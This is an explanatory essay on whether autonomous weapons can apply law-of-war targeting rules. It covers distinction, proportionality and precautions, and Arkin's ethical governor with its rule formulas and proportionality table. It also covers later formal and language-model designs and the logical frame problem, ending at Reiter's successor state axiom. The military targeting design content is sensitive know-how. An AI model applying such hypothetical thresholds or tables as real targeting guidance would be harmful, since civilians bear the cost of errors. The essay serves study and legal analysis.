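# The frame problem and the representation problem in autonomous weapons that must follow targeting rules

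## What the targeting rules ask of an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. The armed force that uses one must still obey the law of war (also called international humanitarian law), the international rules on conduct in armed conflict. It must also obey its own rules of engagement, the orders that set when, where and how it may use force on a given mission. The parts of both that govern whom or what the force may attack are its targeting rules. When no human checks each strike, the weapon's program has to do part of the checking. This raises two old problems in artificial intelligence: how a program picks out the facts that matter (the frame problem), and how it comes to hold those facts in a form it can use (the representation problem).

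A case from Afghanistan illustrates the difficulty. In July 2006 a US drone observed a large group of Taliban insurgents standing in rows on open ground. According to CBS News' *U.S. To Probe Leaked Photo Of Taliban*, US forces considered bombing the group of more than 100. They watched it for a long while, concluded that it was in a cemetery and was probably burying fighters whom coalition troops had killed nearby that day, and did not strike. NBC News, which published the photograph, reported that officers had wanted to attack but that rules of engagement protecting cemeteries stopped them. The military's statement gave no reason for the decision not to strike.

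Nobody in this story doubted that the men were fighters. A program could have correctly found human figures and rifles in the image without settling whether to fire. The law of war alone might well have allowed the strike, since a fighter at a funeral has neither surrendered nor fallen wounded, but on NBC's account an order about cemeteries ruled it out. The image held only part of what the officers needed. They had also been watching for minutes or hours, and they knew about the fighting earlier in the day.

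### Which weapons count as autonomous

There is no internationally agreed definition of an autonomous weapon, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) notes, but the US and Red Cross definitions are nearly the same. US policy is set out in Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon as any weapon system that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by ...", as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). This includes systems that an operator can override, as long as they need no further input to strike. The definition may change, because a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. In July, Just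 Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), whose mandate includes promoting the law of war, uses almost the same words but adds that inputs from the environment and a generalized "target profile" trigger the strike (ICRC, 2026). A target profile is the set of sensor readings that a weapon's makers have built it to treat as a target, such as the shape, heat signature and speed of a type of military vehicle.

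An autonomous weapon does not require artificial intelligence. A landmine fits the definition, and so do the automatic guns that defend warships against incoming missiles. The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) gives the example of a sentry gun that fires at anything moving in a given area. Its commander can switch it off, but while it is on, it selects and engages targets by itself.

Until recently, autonomous weapons were used mostly against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, usually with civilians absent or fenced out and a human supervisor able to intervene, as the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) describes. However, *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) reports that a swarm of ten autonomous drones killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut in Ukraine about two years earlier, probably the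 first deaths of their kind, and that similar weapons killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. The drones' maker said of the Bakhmut attack, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". When a weapon is used this way, whoever chose the area is left to do nearly all the sorting of lawful from unlawful targets.

The law places its duties on people. In the ICRC's view, a human always makes the decision to attack, by launching the weapon, and must answer for every strike it might make, wherever and whenever it is active. But this human does not know which person or object will trigger a strike, or when, so the program has to handle whatever the human cannot foresee.

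Whether the law permits that handover is disputed. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, 2021) sets out two readings. On the first, only effects matter under the law of war, and a military may combine humans and machines as it likes provided the effects are lawful. On the second, the law also requires humans to make certain evaluations themselves, so even a machine that sorted every target correctly would not be enough. Whether a program can apply the targeting rules matters most on the first reading, but it still matters on the second because a commander has to know what the weapon will do.

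### The rules

The main treaty is Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. By June 2025, 175 states had ratified it, according to the encyclopedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States signed it but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey have not signed. The ICRC pairs each of the targeting rules below with a rule of customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty.

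**Distinction.** Article 48 obliges the parties to a conflict to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants, and between civilian objects and military objectives, and to direct their operations only against military objectives. Article 51 protects civilians from attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". The protocol does not define direct participation, and an ICRC example shows that it can depend on motive. A civilian who steals weapons from a military base for profit keeps civilian protection, but one who steals them to help the enemy may lawfully be attacked for as long as the participation lasts. A camera could record the same scene in both cases.

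Article 52 sets a two-part test for objects. The object must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or neutralizing it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Tanks and warships contribute by nature. A hotel contributes by use while troops sleep in it, and a bridge contributes by purpose when enemy forces are about to cross it. The ICRC points out that a weapon triggered by the signature of an enemy submarine is unlikely to strike a merchant ship, but one triggered by the type of utility truck that enemy soldiers have taken over may well hit similar trucks full of fleeing civilians.

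Article 41 forbids attacks on a person who is *hors de combat* (out of the fight), meaning someone who is in the enemy's power, clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or cannot fight back because of wounds or sickness. A lawful target can gain this protection within seconds, and loses it by committing a hostile act or trying to escape. States have not agreed on a sign of surrender. Belgium and France take a white flag to mean surrender, while Canada and the United States take it as a wish to negotiate. The ICRC observes that a soldier putting down a rifle and one about to shoulder it may produce similar sensor readings. Wounded soldiers may lie still, gesture incoherently from pain, or move towards the enemy line in search of a medic.

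**Proportionality.** Under article 51, even an attack on a legitimate military target is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The protocol gives no unit for measuring harm or advantage, and no ratio at which harm becomes excessive. Expected harm includes foreseeable indirect effects, such as those of damaging infrastructure a city depends on. The military advantage of a strike depends on the rest of the war. If a force sends loitering munitions (drones that circle until they find a target) against radars as part of an assault on an air-defence system, it may, according to the ICRC, weigh each strike in light of the whole assault. Two identical radars can therefore differ in military value without any difference in their radar signatures.

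**Precautions.** Article 57 requires constant care to spare civilians. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective, choose means and methods that limit civilian harm, and give effective warning of attacks that may affect civilians unless circumstances do not permit it. They must also cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. This last duty is difficult to meet with an autonomous weapon because the facts can change after launch. A truck that carried soldiers when the commander launched the weapon may be carrying refugees by the time the weapon finds it.

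When there is doubt whether a person is a civilian, article 50 requires the attacker to treat that person as one. Article 52 likewise requires the attacker, in case of doubt, to presume that objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship, are not in military use. Article 41 contains no such presumption for surrender. It protects anyone whom the attacker recognizes, or in the circumstances should recognize, as out of the fight.

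The presumption of civilian status gives programmers a useful default when classification fails, but the treaty does not specify how much doubt triggers it. The ICRC would have the attacker ask whether there are sufficient indicators to warrant an attack. The presumption also works only if the attacker recognizes the doubt. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a US Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in August 2009, when radio intercepts, snipers with high-power scopes and a machine-gun team all indicated enemy movement in one place. Ramos authorized fire, and two Rangers were wounded. The conclusion was wrong even though every input supported it. Similarly, the presumption would not stop a program that assigns a high probability to a false label.

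Ramos goes on to argue that machines cannot replace human judgement in close ground combat, but the story alone does not establish this. It describes human error, and Ramos grants that software comparing the sensor feeds might have changed the outcome. The story does show that soldiers do not apply the rules flawlessly either.

### Kinds of object and judgements about circumstances

Some rules depend on what kind of thing a target is. The protocol protects hospitals, for example, and a military can mark a region's known hospitals on a map and have a program refuse any strike on those coordinates. Such rules suit software like the "ethical governor" proposed by the roboticist Ronald Arkin, which would check each lethal action against coded rules. The ban on excessive harm does not cover a fixed class of attacks that anyone could mark on a map, because dropping the same bomb on the same building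 may be lawful one day and unlawful the next.

Most of the rules fall between these two, and applying a simple rule often means applying a harder one. A list can settle whether a building is a hospital, but not whether that hospital has lost its protection. A hospital loses its protection if someone uses it, outside its humanitarian function, for acts harmful to the enemy, and then only after a warning has gone unheeded. To apply that exception, an attacker has to know what is going on inside the building and what counts as a harmful act.

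The ICRC concludes that judgements about people's status are qualitative and cannot be reduced to numerical values in a target profile. This is persuasive for profiles that engineers write by hand, but less obviously true of systems that learn from examples, because nobody has to give them a formula. The ICRC also objects to those systems on the ground that firing a weapon amounts to firing blind if its users cannot understand, predict or explain what it will do. This objection is about control and would hold even if the system's classifications were usually good.

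An autonomous weapon must also follow rules of engagement, which may be stricter than the law of war, as the reported order about cemeteries was, but cannot authorize what the law forbids. These rules also differ between forces in the same country at the same time. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (2)* reports that US troops in Operation Enduring Freedom worked under rules that permitted "anticipatory self-defense" and set a much lower threshold for lethal force than those of the NATO-led force in Afghanistan. A weapon moved from one command to the other would have needed different instructions, even for an encounter with the same men on the same road.

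Self-defence under such rules often depends on hostile intent, which US forces define as the threat of imminent use of force against them or those they protect, so applying the rule means judging what someone is about to do. In one of Ramos's examples, a child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. A person at an upstairs window may be hanging out washing or getting ready to shoot. Soldiers decide between these possibilities using whatever they know, such as the time of day, whether the street has emptied, or what happened on that corner last week. No rule of engagement lists every fact that could be relevant, and it is hard to see how one could.

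The philosopher Michał Klincewicz argued in 2015 that a weapon can follow targeting rules only if it solves, or at least approximates a solution to, both the frame problem and the representation problem. The frame problem began in logic as the question of how to state what an action changes without listing everything it leaves unchanged. Philosophers have since widened it into what may be called the relevance problem, which asks how a reasoner finds the facts that matter, such as a battle earlier in the day, without examining all the irrelevant ones.

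The representation problem is how a machine gets internal states that stand for the features of the world its rules mention. A programmer can easily type "is a combatant" into a rule, but something in the machine must connect that phrase to people on the battlefield.

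## How targeting rules are written into a program

The ethical governor is an early, detailed attempt to write targeting rules into a weapon's program. Ronald Arkin developed it at the Georgia Institute of Technology with Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan, in a three-year project for the US Army Research Office. In *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment*, Arkin (2009) describes the aim as an artificial "conscience" that keeps a robot's actions within the law of war and the rules of engagement.

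Arkin's governor is named after James Watt's governor for the steam engine, which kept the engine running within set bounds. Arkin's governor sits between the software that chooses a robot's actions and the hardware that carries them out. When other software proposes an attack, the governor allows it, changes how the robot will carry it out, or blocks it, but it does not pick targets itself.

### From sensor readings to a verdict

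The robot's perception software assigns each possible target a perceptual class, such as "combatant" or "noncombatant", and a measure of certainty. Before the mission, people set a threshold for each class. A target whose certainty reaches the threshold counts as "discriminated". The robot may not fire at a target below the threshold, although it could move to get a better view. If the threshold for "combatant" were 0.9, the rest of the program would treat a target labelled "combatant" with certainty 0.91 the same as one with certainty 0.99. Additional Protocol I does not specify how much doubt should protect a person from attack, so whoever sets the threshold decides this.

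An "evidence generator" then combines these labels with the mission orders, the map and any outside intelligence to produce true-or-false statements, for example that the target is near a medical facility or inside the "kill zone" where the orders permit attacks. It posts them on a "blackboard", a shared store that the rest of the governor reads. The governor recomputes the statements each time the control software proposes an action, so it has little need to work out which old facts still hold after something changes, the task that gave rise to the frame problem in logic.

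The governor stores each rule as a record that contains the rule's type (prohibition or obligation), its origin, an English description for the operator, whether it is active, and a formula that the program can evaluate. It keeps rules from the law of war in long-term memory, where changing them requires special two-key permission, and rules of engagement in short-term memory, because they change with the mission. A military that moved such a weapon to a command with different rules of engagement would load those into short-term memory instead.

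The formula for the rule on cultural property consists of two symbols:

`TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark`

The governor forbids the attack when both statements are true. The formula is in propositional logic, where each symbol stands for a whole statement and has no parts the program can examine. The formula doesn't define "cultural" or "landmark", and a programmer could rename the second symbol "X17" without changing any of the governor's decisions.

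The formula also differs from the rule it encodes. The English description in the same record protects cultural property itself, such as buildings dedicated to religion, art or science. The formula protects any target near such a building, so it is stricter than the description, and somebody has to decide what counts as near. The record for hospitals has a different gap. Its description states that hospitals may "in no circumstances" be attacked, and it omits the exception for a hospital that has lost its protection. Both departures err towards holding fire, which may be sensible in a prototype, but they are the programmers' choices about how the machine applies the law.

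With the statements and rules in place, the governor works through a fixed sequence:

1. A commander must have authorized lethal force, there must be a military need for it, and a person must have accepted responsibility.
2. The target must be discriminated.
3. Every active prohibition must be false. A single true one stops the attack. If the reason is that the target has surrendered or is wounded, the program reclassifies the person as a noncombatant and notifies friendly forces to take a prisoner.
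4. At least one active obligation must be true, such as an order to engage enemy convoys.
5. The governor searches for a weapon and a release point that keep the harm within limits.
6. It passes the attack on in that form, or suppresses it and reports the reason to the operator and the planning software.

The program checks the prohibitions first, so no order to attack can override them. Because of the fourth step, the absence of a prohibition is not enough to permit an attack, so the robot holds fire if someone forgets to enter an order. Forgetting to enter a prohibition is more dangerous, and so is leaving a hospital off the map. If the hospital is missing, the program evaluates "the target is near a hospital" as false and moves on to the next check.

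### Proportionality as a search

The fifth step stands in for the legal ban on excessive civilian harm. The program starts with the most effective weapon for the target and considers every release point from which that weapon would destroy it. It discards any point that would break a prohibition, for instance because the blast would reach a hospital. For each remaining point, it estimates building damage and casualties, then keeps the point with the lowest total. Finally, it checks a table to see whether that total is acceptable for the target's importance, rated from 1 to 5.

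| Military necessity | No collateral damage | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 2 | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 3 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| 4 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| 5 (highest) | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |

If the total is too high, the program moves to a less effective weapon and searches again. If no weapon passes, it suppresses the attack.

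The designers described the values in this table as purely hypothetical, but the table shows that a program must replace the treaty's word "excessive" with a category for the harm, a category for the advantage, and a verdict for every combination. The search also stops at the first weapon that gives an acceptable result, so it can miss a weapon further down the list that would do the job with less harm. The duty in article 57 to choose means and methods that limit civilian harm seems to require more than this.

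### Two simulated missions

Arkin's group tested the governor in MissionLab, a simulator for robot missions. A simulated drone flew a set route and was authorized to attack gatherings of enemy soldiers, small convoys and tanks, but only inside two kill zones. The designers gave these targets a military necessity of 2, which they describe as "relatively low" in one place and "moderate" in another. They also set the control software to propose an attack on every enemy it identified, so that the governor would have attacks to block.

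In the first scenario, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery, much as a real drone had in Afghanistan in 2006. The blackboard held statements that the target was discriminated, was a gathering of soldiers, was inside the kill zone and was near a cultural landmark. The first and last of these triggered the prohibition on cultural property. The governor blocked the attack and reported which constraint was responsible.

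The US officers in 2006 reportedly held fire because of a rule of engagement. The simulated drone held fire because its designers had counted a cemetery as a cultural landmark and classified the rule under the law of war. If their definition of landmarks had excluded cemeteries, no other constraint they listed for the mission would have protected the funeral.

In the second, harder scenario, the drone found an enemy convoy near a hospital, a heavily populated apartment building and a stationary taxi. No prohibition applied at the outset and the order to engage enemy convoys did, so the governor searched for an acceptable release point. It rejected one from which a 500-pound bomb would have damaged the hospital. It also had to avoid the apartment building, because a necessity of 2 allows only low collateral damage. The program then found a point that spared both buildings, and the governor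 allowed the strike, although it might kill the people in the taxi. Someone had entered the necessity value before the flight, and at a value of 1 the table would have forbidden the same strike.

These runs showed that the logic gives the intended verdict when its inputs are correct. The designers and their simulator supplied those inputs: the landmarks, the thresholds, the necessity level, and the invented weapon statistics behind the damage estimates. The designers had not yet chosen how to update a target's classification with outside intelligence, such as news of a battle earlier in the day. They called accurate discrimination of targets in the fog of war a "major assumption" of their research, though they expected engineers to meet it eventually. Critics reply that this assumes the hard part is solved. Schieman (2022), in *LAWS and the Law*, adds that abstract rules vary in kind and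 meaning and may require reasoning about the whole situation.

### Arkin's case for the machine

Arkin compares the robot with real soldiers, who also break the rules in combat. His chapter in *Perspectives on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, published by the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA, 2017), gives several reasons why future robots might obey the law of war better than people do. A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold fire when identification is uncertain, even if that means being destroyed. It has no fear or anger to affect its decisions. It could carry sensors better than a soldier's eyes and combine more sources of information in the same time. In a mixed unit, it could also watch for violations by anyone and report them, and its presence alone might make soldiers behave better.

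Another reason is that people under stress fit new information to what they already expect and neglect whatever contradicts it, which psychologists call "scenario fulfillment." Arkin gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. This tendency was believed to have contributed. Arkin thinks engineers can build robots without this weakness.

The point about self-protection is the most convincing of these, because it does not require the robot to see any better than a soldier. An army can choose to lose a machine in situations where it could not reasonably order a person to wait and be shot. But the robot will hold fire in doubtful cases only if its measured certainty is low in those cases. The argument from scenario fulfillment is weaker, because a classifier trained on examples can assign a wrong label with high confidence even though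 a program is not subject to stress, and the governor would accept that label. Arkin presents the claims about sensors and information as forecasts, writing in 2017 that battlefield use of this technology was probably "a decade or two away".

Arkin's position is based partly on robots' lack of emotion, but the same Army project also produced an "ethical adaptor", which uses a computational model of guilt to change the robot's behaviour after an unethical action. In a survey that Arkin summarizes in the project's final report, just under half of respondents thought guilt would be useful in a military robot, while three quarters opposed giving it anger.

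The survey is also relevant to whether "better than a soldier" is the right standard. About two thirds of respondents wanted higher ethical standards for robots than for soldiers, though those from the military and policymaking were more likely than the others to want the same standards for both. The typical respondent was an American or Western European man in his twenties or thirties with a favourable view of robots, so the result does not represent the public. But it suggests that even people who view robots favourably might not accept one that only matched human conduct.

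Arkin also concedes that the rules themselves are hard to code. They are abstract, their conditions are imprecise and can change meaning with context, the actions they call for may be vague, and they can conflict. The governor resolves conflicts between a prohibition and an obligation by always following the prohibition. Whoever writes the constraints has to deal with the other difficulties.

### Legal tests with learned inputs

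Arkin's chapter for UNODA describes several related systems. At the US Naval Postgraduate School, researchers gave unmanned underwater vehicles constraints that monitor a mission and catch violations before they occur. In one test, a vehicle had to complete a search while staying out of forbidden regions. A vehicle that can locate itself can follow this rule because the regions have coordinates. Terms such as "combatant" can't be defined by coordinates, and a later group of designers proposed using machine learning to apply them.

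*Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices* (Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, 2022) proposes a framework with two parts. The "cognitive" part, which may use neural networks, identifies the available attacks, predicts their results and scores them. The "reasoning" part applies explicit legal tests to those scores. In Kwik and colleagues' view, the law requires a commander to be able to show that the tests took place, but nobody expects a commander to give the exact weight attached to each life or building. They conclude that the tests should be transparent, while the scoring can be less so.

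They arrange the tests around the targeting cycle, the sequence in which NATO and US commanders set goals, analyse targets, choose weapons, assign them, attack and assess the results. Each possible attack has a score for incidental harm to civilians, *IH*, and another for military advantage, *MA*. The proportionality test is then

*IH / MA ≤ p*

where *p* is the highest ratio of harm to advantage that is not excessive. A second test applies when several targets offer a similar advantage, and selects the one with the least expected harm. A third compares the available attacks and picks the one with the lowest ratio of harm to advantage.

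The results of an attack are uncertain, so the system uses expected scores. It multiplies the score of each possible result by the probability of that result and adds the products. Suppose a strike has a 90 percent chance of causing harm scored at 2 and a 10 percent chance of causing harm scored at 30. The expected harm is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 30 = 4.8. If the expected advantage is 6, the ratio of harm to advantage is 0.8. The strike is lawful if *p* is 1 and unlawful if *p* is 0.5.

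No treaty sets a value for *p*. US military practice includes a similar figure, the "non-combatant casualty value", and *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) uses it as a threshold for civilian harm when testing language models' targeting decisions. But a ceiling that a military sets for its own operations is a policy, and an attack below it could still be excessive if the target has little military value.

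The third test is also questionable. The program would prefer an attack with a harm of 10 and an advantage of 20, a ratio of 0.5, to one with a harm of 3 and an advantage of 5, a ratio of 0.6, even though the first does more than three times the harm. Kwik and colleagues defend the ratio by arguing that commanders may reject a precaution that sacrifices too much military advantage. That is a fair reading of what is feasible when choosing between two ways of striking one target, but the ratio is less convincing as a general measure of minimal harm.

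*Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law* (Zurek, Kwik and van Engers, 2023) develops the framework further and restates its formulas. The proportionality formula, as printed, seems to contain a mistake. A strike passes if its expected military advantage is no greater than *p* times its score for civilian welfare, which rises as harm falls. If two strikes would do civilians the same harm, the one with the greater military advantage is therefore more likely to fail, which is the reverse of what the treaty requires. A reader can catch this because the test is an explicit formula. The same fault would be much harder to find in a trained network, which supports the paper's case for keeping the legal tests explicit.

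Most of the difficulty is in setting the scores, as Zurek and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest using either a formula or a model trained on human judgements. To train the model, people would score many possible attack results for military advantage, civilian lives and so on, and the model would learn to predict such scores for new cases. The value the machine assigns to a museum or a hotel full of guests would then come from the people who scored the examples. Zurek and colleagues leave open whether that amounts to human control over the weapon.

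The 2023 version also adds a module for distinction, which removes any attack aimed directly at a person or object that the law protects. The paper takes the module's function as "granted", though it notes that in practice the module would need sophisticated recognition of objects and situations. Arkin's prototype started from the same assumption fourteen years earlier. The paper says such modules should soon be feasible for tasks like telling military aircraft from civilian ones, but that judging direct participation in hostilities is much harder. A companion paper, *Can a Military Autonomous Device Follow International Humanitarian Law?* (2022), reports an experimental verification of the model, but it checks the legal tests, which were less in doubt than the recognition they depend on.

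Other researchers object to quantifying proportionality. *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* argues that heavy reliance on computational models may replace the contextual judgement that the law requires and make civilian harm seem normal. A model's results can also depend heavily on the expert verdicts coded into it. In *System Dynamics Model for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations* (2026), Maathuis coded expert verdicts for 54 combinations of civilian injury, civilian death and military advantage, each at three levels, with or without damage to civilian objects. Of these, 34 counted as proportionate when injury meant only physical injury, and 30 when it included psychological harm.

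Maathuis ran repeated simulations on this table and reports that counting psychological harm raises the share of disproportionate verdicts from 37.0 to 44.4 percent. With every combination equally likely, these percentages are 20 and 24 of the table's 54 combinations. The increase comes entirely from a net change of four verdicts in the table, so the simulation adds no evidence for it. The exercise does show that a decision about the meaning of "injury", made before any mission, can turn a permitted attack into a forbidden one.

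### Rules left in plain English

Some designs from 2025 and 2026 leave the rules in ordinary language and have a language model apply them. *Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026) gives a model ten rules of engagement for guarding a checkpoint, and a second model checks its decisions against them. One rule forbids lethal force unless sensor evidence confirms hostile intent. Another calls for defensive monitoring whenever intent is ambiguous.

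To code the condition "hostile intent is confirmed" for Arkin's governor, a programmer would have had to build a component that outputs true or false for it. A language model can take the phrase as written and apply it to a case that nobody listed in advance, but nobody can tell from the rule alone how the model will apply it. Adding a second model helps only to the extent that the two make different mistakes.

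*Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos et al., 2026) returns to a design closer to the governor. It covers staff agents, which are language models that help with military staff work. Their tasks are difficult to cover exhaustively with fixed rules, so the design adds formal monitors that check the agents' actions against obligations such as rules of engagement, targeting law and medical protections. Each blocked action comes with a verdict citing a particular clause. The logic the design draws on can also state conditions about the past, for example that a warning came before an attack. A programmer using Arkin's propositional formulas would need a ready-made symbol for each such fact.

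*A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (Aueawatthanaphisut, 2026) describes a civilian descendant of Arkin's governor. It uses a language model, trained on a dataset of everyday moral judgements, to assess the ethical risk of a robot arm's tasks, and it overrides the arm if the risk crosses a threshold. Programmers therefore don't have to write a separate prohibition for every danger, but each block rests on a risk score, whereas a block by Arkin's governor could be traced to a specific rule.

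*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) focuses more on who is accountable for the machine. It proposes a registry that ties every AI system to an identified legal person, with legal clauses that software evaluates at the time of each act. Its definition of AI agents is broad enough to include autonomous weapon systems. For defence, the mission plan itself would become a set of these clauses. The proposal keeps the division between deterministic clauses, which a program can compute, and clauses whose meaning it has to interpret.

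It is also unclear how a military would determine whether any of these systems is good enough. In December 2024, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, announced seven contracts to develop benchmarks for this under a programme called ASIMOV (DARPA, 2024). The benchmarks are meant to measure how ethically difficult a given use of autonomy is and how ready a system is for it.

*Policy Cards* (2025) avoids much of the difficulty by leaving the program less to decide. It describes a machine-readable set of rules for an assistant that helps plan drone missions for a coalition. The rules forbid any autonomous use of weapons and require the assistant to escalate every target designation. A program can check these rules easily because they depend on the kind of action the assistant requests, not on whether a person in an image is a combatant.

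## The frame problem in logic

Arkin's governor deals mostly with the present, but a program that plans ahead has to work out what will be true after future actions. In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes (1969) wanted to design such a program, which would decide what to do by proving in a formal language that a plan would achieve its goal.

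McCarthy and Hayes used the situation calculus, a form of logic for describing a changing world. A situation is the complete state of the universe at one instant. Nobody can describe a situation in full, so a program holds only some facts about it. A "fluent" is a property that can be true in one situation and false in another, such as whether it is raining in a particular place. The expression *result(p, a, s)* stands for the situation that follows when person *p* carries out action *a* in situation *s*. To check a plan, the program starts from its facts about the present, applies the rule for each action in turn, and checks whether the goal is true in the final situation.

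McCarthy and Hayes tried to prove in logic that a person could start a phone conversation by looking up someone's number and then dialling it. Their premises included that the caller had a phone book and a telephone, that the other person was at home, and that dialling the number of a person at home starts a conversation. The proof failed because nothing in the premises implied that, after looking up the number, the caller still had the telephone or the other person was still at home. They repaired the proof by adding both facts to the rule about looking up numbers, and called the repair "quite ad hoc".

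### Painting and moving

A simpler example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*. Suppose a program has two rules:

- After someone paints an object a certain colour, the object has that colour.
- After someone moves an object to a certain place, the object is in that place.

Suppose a program reasons deductively from two rules: painting an object gives it the new colour, and moving an object puts it in the new place. Object A is red and in the house, and someone paints it blue. A person would conclude that A is now blue and still in the house, but the program can conclude only that A is blue. A deduction is valid only if its conclusion is true in every case that fits the premises, and the two rules are consistent with painted objects jumping into the garden. If someone then moves A to the garden, the program can prove that A is in the garden but can no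 longer prove that it is blue, because neither rule implies that moving an object leaves its colour unchanged.

The obvious remedy is to add the missing rules, called frame axioms. One would state that painting an object does not change its position, and another that moving it does not change its colour. But most actions leave most properties alone, so a designer needs almost M times N frame axioms for M actions and N properties. If a program has 100 actions and 1,000 properties, and each action changes three properties, the designer has to write 997 frame axioms per action, or 99,700 in total. Brachman and Levesque (2005), in *Actions*, put the number at about twice M times N, because the designer also needs axioms stating that false properties stay false.

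The frame problem in logic is how to describe what an action or event changes without also listing everything it leaves unchanged. For a weapon's program, that list would have to state that a nearby school is still a school after a truck drives down the road, and that a combatant is still a combatant after it rains.

Frame axioms can also be wrong. Gryz (2013), in *The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy*, gives an example with toy blocks. Lifting block B off block A normally leaves the top of block C clear, so a designer might write that as a frame axiom. But if lifting B makes block D land on C, the axiom is false. A designer who writes 99,700 of these by hand will probably get some wrong.

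### The default of persistence

People don't seem to carry such a list in their heads. They assume that a fact still holds unless they know of something that changed it. This assumption is called the default of persistence, or the common-sense law of inertia. A program that could use it would need no frame axioms.

Classical logic cannot express this default of persistence because it is monotonic, which means that adding a premise never removes a conclusion. The default has exceptions that nobody can list in advance. For example, moving an object normally leaves its colour unchanged, but not if someone moves it into a pot of paint. A program that has concluded "A is still red" must be able to withdraw that conclusion when it learns about the paint, which classical logic does not allow.

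Researchers therefore developed non-monotonic logics, in which new information can cancel old conclusions. Raymond Reiter's default logic, from 1980, adds rules that a program may apply as long as nothing contradicts them. Reiter's "frame default" replaces the whole list of frame axioms with a single rule for persistence. If a fact holds before an action, and it is consistent to assume that it still holds afterwards, the program concludes that it does.

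The rule is circular as it stands, because whether an assumption is consistent depends on what else the program can conclude, and that depends partly on this same rule. Reiter dealt with this by testing whole sets of conclusions. A proposed set is acceptable if applying the rules, with consistency judged against that set, produces exactly the same set.

Sometimes more than one set passes the test. In a well-known example, Quakers tend to be pacifists, Republicans tend not to be, and Richard Nixon was both. Nixon is a pacifist in one acceptable set but not in another. A cautious program that asserts only what all acceptable sets share therefore draws no conclusion about whether he was a pacifist. That seems right for Nixon, but the same thing can happen in cases where only one answer makes sense.

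### The Yale shooting problem

McCarthy proposed a different non-monotonic method, circumscription. A designer writes that properties persist through actions unless something "abnormal" happens, and the logic then allows only those courses of events in which as little as possible is abnormal. Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, tested circumscription on a story so simple that everyone agrees how it ends. The story is known as the Yale shooting problem because both worked at Yale.

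A person, whom later writers call Fred, is alive. Someone loads a gun, waits for a while, and then shoots Fred. The axioms state that loading makes the gun loaded, that shooting someone with a loaded gun kills them and counts as abnormal for staying alive, and that everything else persists unless it is abnormal. Fred should be dead at the end. But two courses of events satisfy the axioms with as little abnormality as possible:

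| Moment | Expected course | Unwanted course |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Fred alive | Fred alive |
| After loading | Fred alive, gun loaded | Fred alive, gun loaded |
| After waiting | Fred alive, gun loaded | Fred alive, gun unloaded |
| After shooting | Fred dead | Fred alive |
| What is abnormal | Shooting ends Fred's life | Waiting unloads the gun |

The unwanted course comes from reasoning backwards. If nothing abnormal happens to Fred when the trigger is pulled, the gun cannot be loaded, since a loaded gun would kill him. It was loaded before the wait, so the wait must have unloaded it. This is absurd, but it involves only one abnormality, the same number as the expected course, and no course involves fewer. The logic therefore does not rank either course above the other, and it implies only that Fred is alive or dead at the end.

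Hanks and McDermott observed that people assume normality starting with the earliest event and working forward, so they place anything abnormal as late as possible. Other researchers were already building logics that did this. Hanks and McDermott doubted that such logics would help much, because the preference for late abnormality would be the real theory of the reasoning and the logic would only restate it. They also noted that the preference could give the wrong answer. If several years had passed between loading and shooting, it would be reasonable to assume the gun was no longer loaded.

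### One axiom for each property

In 1991 Reiter published a solution that needs only classical logic. For each property, a designer lists the actions that can change it and declares that the list is complete.

For a property *F*, let *P(a, s)* be the conditions under which action *a*, done in situation *s*, makes *F* true, and let *N(a, s)* be the conditions under which it makes *F* false. The completeness assumption is that *F* never changes in any other way. If *F* was false and is now true, *P* must have held, and if *F* was true and is now false, *N* must have held. As long as *P* and *N* never hold together, a designer can combine all this into one "successor state axiom", where *do(a, s)* is the situation after the action:

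*F(do(a, s)) ≡ P(a, s) ∨ (F(s) ∧ ¬N(a, s))*

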